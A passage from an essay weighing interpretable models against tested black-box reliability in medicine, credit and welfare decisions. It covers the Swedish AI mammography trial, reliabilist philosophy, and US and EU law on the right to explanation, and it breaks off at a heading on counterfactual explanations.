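Tabular foundation models are now stronger competition than boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables. It takes in the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the unlabelled ones without further training. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* dates their arrival as serious contenders to early 2025, long after Rudin wrote. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (October 2026) compared 13 models on 19 tables and gave logistic regression an Elo rating of 554, XGBoost (another boosted-tree method) 527 and the best foundation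 model 1503. Nineteen tables are too few to rank models with similar scores, but a gap of more than 900 points is hard to dismiss.

One response is to use the black box to build an interpretable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method that first fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then finds the training rows that the foundation model represents as most similar, fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those rows, and adds the two together. The resulting single set of weights both produces and explains the prediction for that case. Across 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost, another leading boosted-tree method, in 266.

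That is a small sacrifice, but the resulting model is less interpretable than Rudin wants. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't show how each input affected the choice of similar rows or the fitting of the weights. Every loan applicant could also get a different formula, so the lender couldn't read its whole policy in advance, which it could do with the three-rule model.

The choice of metric can also hide a loss in performance. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models for two public decisions. A Portuguese school could give extra tutoring to a quarter of its students and wanted to find those likely to fail. A county in Washington State could inspect a quarter of its houses and wanted to find those worth at least $645,000. The researchers measured both accuracy and precision in the top quarter, the share of correct picks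 among the quarter of cases a model ranked highest.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Students | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students | Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Houses | XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Houses | Decision tree | 0.86 | 0.78 |

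Logistic regression was within a point of XGBoost on accuracy in both cases. For the students, it was also equally good at filling the tutoring places. For the houses, the best readable model scored 7 points below XGBoost on the measure that matters to the assessors. Inspecting a quarter of the roughly 21,600 houses would therefore mean about 380 more wasted visits. Choosing the readable model by overall accuracy would have meant using logistic regression, which scored 10 points below XGBoost on the assessors' measure.

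### Whether people understand the simple models

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand readable models better than black boxes. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in property for the housing task. Each participant saw one black box and one readable model, both with a description of the system and a ranking of its most important inputs. Participants also saw the readable model's formula or tree, and some saw SHAP values for the black box. For each model, they then predicted the output for one student or house and named the most important input overall.

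On average, participants did no better with the readable models and rated them as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the input at the top was the most important, which is often false. The researchers suspect the extra detail overwhelmed people.

The study is evidence against the idea that a model's form alone makes users understand it. But the survey took participants only about ten minutes, and the researchers admit that the question about the most important input confused some participants. Nobody had to find a fault in the model, repair it or weigh a fact it lacked, which are the tasks Rudin has in mind. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had far more knowledge and time than the participants did.

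Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue for a compatible conclusion in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. They accept that high-stakes models should be transparent but hold that understanding also depends on the reader's training and the model's size. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for example, is transparent but too large for anyone to take in. A program can still extract the one branch that applies to a particular person, and this extract is accurate because it comes directly from the model. Some explanations produced after a model is trained are therefore entirely faithful to it, provided the model is transparent.

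### Images, language and weather

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of prior offences. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin agrees that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

Rudin's preferred solution is a network that compares cases. In one design for identifying birds, training selects parts of example photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, as prototypes. The network scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and adds up the scores to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. The comparisons determine the answer, so they are not a post hoc explanation. But deep layers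 still calculate the resemblance, and a user who sees that two patches match may not know whether the network matched their colour, their texture or the background.

In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) share Rudin's view but concede that simple scores and rules may be too inaccurate for complex data. For such data, they suggest models that can be interpreted through larger units, such as groups of genes. One model they describe predicts tumour volume from gene activity by learning a weight for each known pathway, a group of genes that work together. It was at least as accurate as random forests and other methods and used far fewer inputs. A biologist can see which pathways matter to the prediction but cannot work it out by hand.

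The benchmarks above don't include text or weather fields, such as the air pressure at every point on a global grid. Both are more like images than like court records. The small accuracy gaps on those benchmarks are therefore no reason to expect a readable model to match a neural network at forecasting storms or answering questions.

### Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid organisations from using a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway might count as false advertising. This proposal is milder than the title of Rudin's paper because it allows a black box that is more accurate, so the objection that preferring simple models leads to deaths largely does not apply. Rudin admits that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

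Applying the rule requires deciding what "equally well" means. Bell and colleagues' housing models were almost equal in overall accuracy but not in precision. The rule also gives sellers a reason not to look very hard for a competing interpretable model. Rudin's weaker proposal addresses this problem by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. That seems the better place to start, since it would produce the evidence that the stricter rule depends on.

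Rudin reports never having encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. A counterexample would require skilled analysts to make a serious attempt at a readable model, with inputs that experts helped design, and still find that a black box outperforms it by enough to change decisions. They would have to measure the difference with a metric that fits the decision, on data from the place where people will use the model. Tabular foundation models make a counterexample more likely than it was when Rudin wrote, but a higher average rank on public benchmarks isn't enough to establish one.

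A different kind of evidence would count against the benefits Rudin claims. Researchers could plant faults in readable models and in black boxes, and give subject experts enough time to look for them. If the experts found no more faults in the readable models, and were no better at allowing for missing facts when they used those models than when they used black boxes, there would be little reason to give up even one percentage point of accuracy for readability.

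## The view that tested reliability is enough

Rudin's proposed rule doesn't settle what to do when a black box is more accurate than any interpretable model anyone has built. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should generally use such a system, provided tests have shown it works for the task at hand. Philosophers call this view reliabilism, because it bases trust in a method on how dependably it gets the right result rather than on an explanation of how it works.

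### London's argument from medicine

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know almost all the relevant causes. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain how it worked.

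Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing often deserves more trust than the theory behind a treatment, and sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

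London adds that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes this charge in order to dispute it. London's reasoning is that a less accurate model misses some diseases that a better one would catch, or sends more healthy people for needless tests, so choosing it for its simplicity harms patients. But London limits the charge to cases where nobody has good grounds to expect that the simpler model's other benefits will make up for its errors. It would not apply to a hospital that tried both models and found that patients did better with the simpler one.

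The drug examples show that people can be justified in relying on something they don't understand. As Hatherley and colleagues point out, this defeats the case for a complete ban on black boxes but leaves open whether interpretable systems have advantages that outweigh their drawbacks. The mastectomy example is also less similar to algorithms than it looks. Surgeons had a false theory about cancer, whereas people can see how an interpretable model actually calculates its output, even if it has learned something misleading about the disease. London replies that people who can read a model will be tempted to treat its associations as causes, and the asthma rule shows how easily that could happen.

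### Durán's computational reliabilism

"Testing" can mean anything from one score on held-out data to years of trials. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives a more general account, computational reliabilism, of what people need before they rely on an algorithm.

According to Durán, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. The person need not know anything about how the algorithm reached the output. Durán contrasts this definition with that of advocates of transparency, who require someone to show, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and require the person to have reason to believe that this was the path.

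Being right "most of the time" is too weak a test of reliability on its own. Fewer than 1% of women who attend breast screening turn out to have cancer at that screening or before the next, so a program that cleared every woman would be right more than 99% of the time. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) makes a similar objection to an earlier version of the theory, which required a reliable model to be right more often than an unreliable one. A model only slightly better than a very bad one would meet that requirement.

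Durán therefore relies heavily on reliability indicators, which come in three types. One type, technical performance, includes accuracy, how developers collected their data, how the software handles errors and unfamiliar cases, and whether similar methods have worked before. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from hurting someone.

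Scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm uses established knowledge and whether people with the right expertise helped build it. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, searches a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán thinks they had more reason to trust this result than if a program had merely found a pattern in data, because the system drew on accepted biology.

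Social scrutiny means that other experts debate the outputs, try to replicate them and set limits on their use. After the baricitinib announcement, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, especially in people with already impaired immune systems. The team that proposed the drug largely accepted this and narrowed the conditions under which the system's suggestion applied.

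The requirement about scientific practice is hard to reconcile with Durán's claim that justification does not depend on an algorithm's internal workings. Judging whether a system uses accepted biology requires knowing a good deal about how it is built. A neural network trained only on images may contain no biological theory. For such systems, Durán allows experts to assess the outputs afterwards, for example in clinical trials, which brings his view close to London's.

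Durán also does not say how much each indicator should count or what to do when they conflict. Grote thinks the theory is too vague to guide medicine until someone specifies which checks a model must pass and how accurate it must be. This criticism seems fair, although a regulator could fill in these details for a particular use without giving up the general idea.

### A face classifier with an AUC of 0.954

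Durán's main example shows why a high score is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.954. When it was retrained with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

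Durán takes the AUC to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not how many it labels correctly. The difference matters because about 40% of the photographs were of people labelled criminals, a far higher share than in an ordinary crowd. In a crowd of 10,000 where 1 person in 100 is a criminal, a network that correctly labels 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else would flag 90 criminals and 990 others, so 11 of every 12 people it flagged would be innocent.

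Durán's objection would stand even if the network were more accurate. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang used no theory or evidence connecting any of these to the shape of a face. They did not involve psychologists or lawyers, who might have pointed this out. The classifier did well on several technical measures but lacked support from scientific practice and from other experts, so Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing its label when it classifies a person as a criminal.

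Durán also thinks that transparency would not have helped, since a list of the facial measurements behind a label does not show whether the label is right. This is only partly convincing, because Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant, and that would be a good reason to distrust it.

The example is easy because the claim was already implausible. A requirement that outputs fit accepted knowledge is harder to apply when a network finds a pattern that is real but new. Further tests must then settle the matter, preferably on data the developers did not collect. Durán doubts that the face classifier would have stayed as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

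### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest practical support for reliabilism comes from breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. For half the women, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Europe. For the other half, a deep-learning system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total.

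The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table adds counts from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

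| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This difference was not statistically significant, but the interval just excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had ruled unacceptable. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not much worse on this outcome, but did not establish whether it was better.

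The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 were probably cancers that would have been found at a later screening, or never. Without them, AI support found about 77% of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, compared with 73.8% for screening without AI.

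Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a life or lead to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report the encouraging finding that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer. But Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

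In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, radiologists saw an overall score for every examination. They could also see marks that Transpara placed on suspicious spots, each with its own risk score from 1 to 98, but only for examinations that scored 8 or more, about 30% of the total. They read each examination without the marks before switching them on. The researchers also told them to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

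A mark shows where the system found something suspicious but not why. A radiologist can still examine the spot and form an opinion, and researchers can compare marks with biopsy results. Medical Device Network reports that the trial's researchers considered access to the scores and marks important, since it might make radiologists more cautious about recalling low-risk women and less likely to overlook cancers in high-risk ones. The researchers did not test the system without marks, so the trial cannot show how well radiologists would have done with the scores alone.

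The trial is good evidence that doctors can use a network safely without understanding its workings, when the network points to its findings and a radiologist makes the decision. It's weaker evidence against Rudin, because the researchers did not include an interpretable model. Grote discusses one such model, which judges a breast lesion by comparing it with stored examples. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. This task was different from screening, but the result gives no reason to think an interpretable system could already have replaced Transpara.

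### Babic and colleagues on false understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that regulators should not require post hoc explanations, which are meant to make a black box understandable without making it less accurate. Such an explanation only approximates the black box, so doctors may wrongly believe they understand the system. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

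They add that when a tiny change to an image alters the explanation, as Lipton warned it can, even experts may be unable to say why. An inaccurate explanation can mislead people investigating a failure. A legal requirement would also force developers to avoid models that are too complex for a simple explanation to approximate, and some of those may be the most accurate.

Babic and colleagues criticize post hoc explanations much as Rudin does but draw a different conclusion. They think that accuracy matters more than understanding for most diagnosis and treatment, and that regulators should ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI-based devices as substantially equivalent to ones already on the market, usually without a trial. Babic and colleagues compare AI to prescription drugs, which many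 doctors trust because a regulator has approved them, even though they do not know how the trials were done.

Even these critics of explanation do not think tested reliability is enough for deciding who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to choose among patients, they think it should use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

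Their argument is strongest against requiring explanations for approval. They accept that researchers can use rough explanations to generate hypotheses to test. An explanation that is wrong in some cases may still help a developer find a fault, as LIME did with the newsgroup classifier, as long as the developer confirms the fault in another way.

### Whether results carry over to new settings

Grote argues that London's comparison with drugs does not hold when a system moves to a new hospital. Researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over if the trial included the relevant kinds of patient. A model may fail even at another hospital in the same city, because its staff use a different camera or label their data differently. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, the system could not grade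 many images because of poor lighting.

A reliabilist can reply that this is a reason to test the system in the new hospital. The problem in Thailand emerged during use, and no explanation of the network would have revealed how the rooms were lit. Grote agrees that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. But transparency can sometimes reveal a weakness before patients are at risk. Researchers who examined models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays found that many relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A hospital that knew this would have had good reason to expect problems. Medical data sets are also often too small to cover every setting in which a model might fail.

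The Swedish results have the same limitation. Lång and colleagues report that all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, that the 16 radiologists who read them worked at a single centre, and that most had more than five years' experience. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the system worked equally well across ethnic groups.

Results from other countries are encouraging, but the studies tested different things. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Neither study assigned women at random. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares the Swedish trial, which found 29% more cancers with AI, with two other prospective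 studies. Detection was 14% higher in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, and 4% higher in a study where AI replaced one of two radiologists. The review advises against using its combined estimate because the studies addressed different questions.

Unlike an aspirin tablet, software also changes after a trial ends. The Swedish researchers tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. The top score determines which women get a second radiologist, so even an update that seems to be an improvement changes the procedure that the trial tested.

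### Whether clinicians can work with a black box

A trial measures how well a system does on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. Grote objects that a doctor who doesn't know what a prediction is based on has little reason to override it, and may simply defer to the system. The marks in the Swedish trial partly solve this problem, because a radiologist can look at the place they indicate. A doctor has nothing as easy to inspect when a system predicts kidney failure from an entire medical record.

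Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it properly. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them, and the paper cites evidence that they do so more when the algorithm seems opaque. Patients may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and follow than with a very accurate black box that doctors ignore. In one study the paper describes, some pathologists wanted software only to draw attention to suspicious areas and did not think it had to be very accurate. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always putting accuracy first may also be a lethal prejudice.

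This is a good objection to choosing a system by its test score, but it is less effective against London, who also wants trials that measure how patients fare. If opacity causes doctors to ignore a system, a trial of doctors using it should show less benefit. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working with a black box found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without one, so opacity did not prevent them from benefiting. Hatherley and colleagues could reply that an interpretable system might have helped even more. Testing this would require comparing the two, and as of 2023 Grote knew of no study that had tested explanation methods on medical professionals in realistic conditions.

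### What a validation programme must contain

Tested reliability is enough only if the tests cover everything people would otherwise try to learn from an explanation. London suggests approving a system for a stated use, as regulators do with drugs. The approval would have to specify the decision, patients, equipment, users and software version. Transpara's results, for example, support its use with one or two radiologists but not as a replacement for both.

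The developers must also measure the outcome that people care about. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that chose patients for additional care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It predicted cost accurately, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. More testing against cost would not have revealed this fault. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

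Independent researchers should then test the system where people will use it, before they rely on it, and report results for different groups of patients. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it this way. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and was wrong in about 88% of its alerts. Doctors had not recognised how poor it was because each saw only one alert at a time.

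Riskier systems also need a trial in which clinicians use them on real patients, and the trial should measure outcomes such as illness or death as well as correct predictions. It should compare the system with both current practice and the best available interpretable model. A trial that omits the interpretable model can justify using the black box over current practice, but it doesn't address the arguments for interpretable models made by Rudin and by Hatherley and colleagues.

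Monitoring must continue for as long as people use the system. Someone must retest it after updates or changes in equipment, and must have the authority to withdraw it if it falls below a standard agreed beforehand. They should also check how clinicians perform without it. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez cautions that this was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so other changes could explain the fall.

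Testing reliability this way requires outcomes that occur soon enough and often enough to count. The Swedish researchers needed about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up to observe 175 interval cancers, and they still could not tell whether AI support had reduced them. When a model predicts once-in-a-century events or conditions decades from now, nobody can run a comparable trial before having to decide whether to trust it.

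## The view that affected people are owed reasons

Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that decides 98% of claims correctly. Out of 100,000 claimants, 2,000 get the wrong answer, and none of them can find that out from the 98% figure. Defenders of tested reliability can correctly reply that a less accurate system would wrong more people, but this doesn't help a claimant who needs to show that the agency misread a payslip, or one whom the agency correctly refused and who wants to know how to qualify next year. On the fourth view, the agency owes each of these people an explanation, even if it decides other people's claims well.

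Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations mainly because a model may have faults that its score doesn't measure. On the view that affected people are owed reasons, the duty to explain remains even if the model has no faults, so better test results can't refute this view. An opponent has to show that people can protect themselves without reasons, or that giving reasons is too great a burden.

### What people need reasons for

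In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues in detail that affected people are owed reasons. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

The interest at stake is "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to look after their own interests under an institution's rules. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability, since spending years qualifying for something makes little sense if an uncorrected error could take it away.

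Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that hold power over people who can't reasonably avoid them, such as courts, welfare agencies and many employers and lenders. A company that recommends films would not owe its users an explanation. The argument also applies to ordinary bureaucracies, which can be just as opaque as algorithms. In one of Vredenburgh's examples, Washington, D.C. began using a model in 2009 to identify weak teachers and fired some of them partly on its results. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

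One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most applicants would not have known what to do with the information. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score probably does not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this connection is doubtful. The case shows that evidence alone is not enough for most people. But it supports giving them expert help at least as strongly as giving them explanations, since Behm's father was able to file the complaint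 with almost no explanation.

### Reasons for a decision and reasons for a rule

Someone refused a loan might want to know which facts about them led to the refusal, what rule the lender applies to everyone, or why that rule is reasonable. Vredenburgh thinks institutions usually owe people the rule and its justification, and less often a detailed account of the individual decision. To plan ahead, people also need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as loan repayment.

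Vredenburgh's best example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, the system would treat them as earning $1,000 every fortnight and calculate that they had claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without learning how the system had handled their own case.

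That worked because the fault was in the rule. If a clerk had instead mistyped one person's income, the published rule would have looked fine, and that person would have needed to see the figures used in their case. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where a single decision matters a great deal, as a loan may to someone on a low income.

No interpretability method can justify a rule. SHAP might show that missed payments lowered a score by three points, but the lender still has to say why it is right to count them. This part of the duty falls on the people who chose the rule, and they can fail to meet it even if the model is simple enough to fit on a card.

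The most serious objection to the right is that it is hard to satisfy. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, an accurate one may be too complicated to understand, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and provide free expert help in applying them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

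For a neural network, the general description might be a simpler model that imitates it, the kind of explanation that Rudin and Babic and colleagues distrust. Vredenburgh accepts that some of these explanations would mislead people. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, Vredenburgh would therefore forbid opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to satisfy the rules. When an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, a vaguer explanation may be enough if it leaves all candidates equally well informed. For the first group of decisions, Vredenburgh's position is close to Rudin's, but it doesn't depend on finding an equally accurate interpretable model.

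Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. One argument for this view is that a wronged claimant mainly wants the correct decision, which an independent reviewer could provide without explaining the first one. Vredenburgh admits that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal, but adds that having one doesn't help people who can't tell whether they should use it. That reply is weaker where review is free and automatic. Even then, a review only corrects the past decision, and the claimant still wouldn't know how to qualify next time.

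### Credit refusals in American law

American lenders have had to give reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. After receiving a complete application, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

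The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, gives the details in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal one. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The law requires reasons for the decision but not for the scoring rule behind it, which leaves out much of what Vredenburgh thinks people need.

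Lenders may choose the reasons in several ways. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. This is easy when the score is a sum of points, but a deep network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs some form of feature attribution.

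In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Lenders must also be able to check the accuracy of any post hoc explanation they rely on, and the CFPB noted that this check may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders who tick the nearest reason on a sample form when it isn't the real one.

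The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites the burden of compliance and a plan to reduce enforcement, and does not argue that an opaque model excuses a lender from giving reasons. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026, but its number and content are so similar to those of the 2022 circular that this may be a mistake. The withdrawn circulars only interpreted the Act and its regulation, so the duty to give specific reasons still applies, but lenders now probably face less risk of federal action if their reasons are inaccurate.

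### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear how much information that meant.

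The answer came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, which was very unlikely to be the score that led to the refusal.

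An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce that decision. When CK sued, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

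The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a formula or describing every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

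The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secret protection must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override a request for access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

CK's case also shows why a rule-level explanation may not be enough. "Equal weighting" described a rule but did not explain why the operator had refused her, and she could not have learned from it that the company had apparently used a different calculation. The ruling helps with both problems because it requires an account of what the company actually did and lets someone with access to the calculation check that account.

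The ruling does not apply to decisions in which a person plays a real part, but it does apply to some companies that only supply scores. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, from 2023, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

### The EU AI Act and Colorado's new law

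Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further because it also applies when a person makes the decision using an AI system's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including creditworthiness checks. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights may ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

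The EU has postponed many of the duties that would support this right. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 113, the main requirements for listed high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The postponed chapter does not include Article 86, but it does include the provision that classifies these systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The amendments do not affect the GDPR right.

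In May 2026, Colorado also replaced its 2024 AI Act, before most people could use it, with a narrower statute on automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. The new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

According to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), a business that makes an adverse decision will have 30 days to explain it and the tool's role in plain language. Consumers will be able to correct factual errors, though not predictions or scores, and to ask for review by a person with authority to overturn the result. The business must provide that review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". In *Colorado Legislature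 Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC complains that many likely users of such tools are exempt and that consumers can't sue, since only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

### Counterfactual explanations

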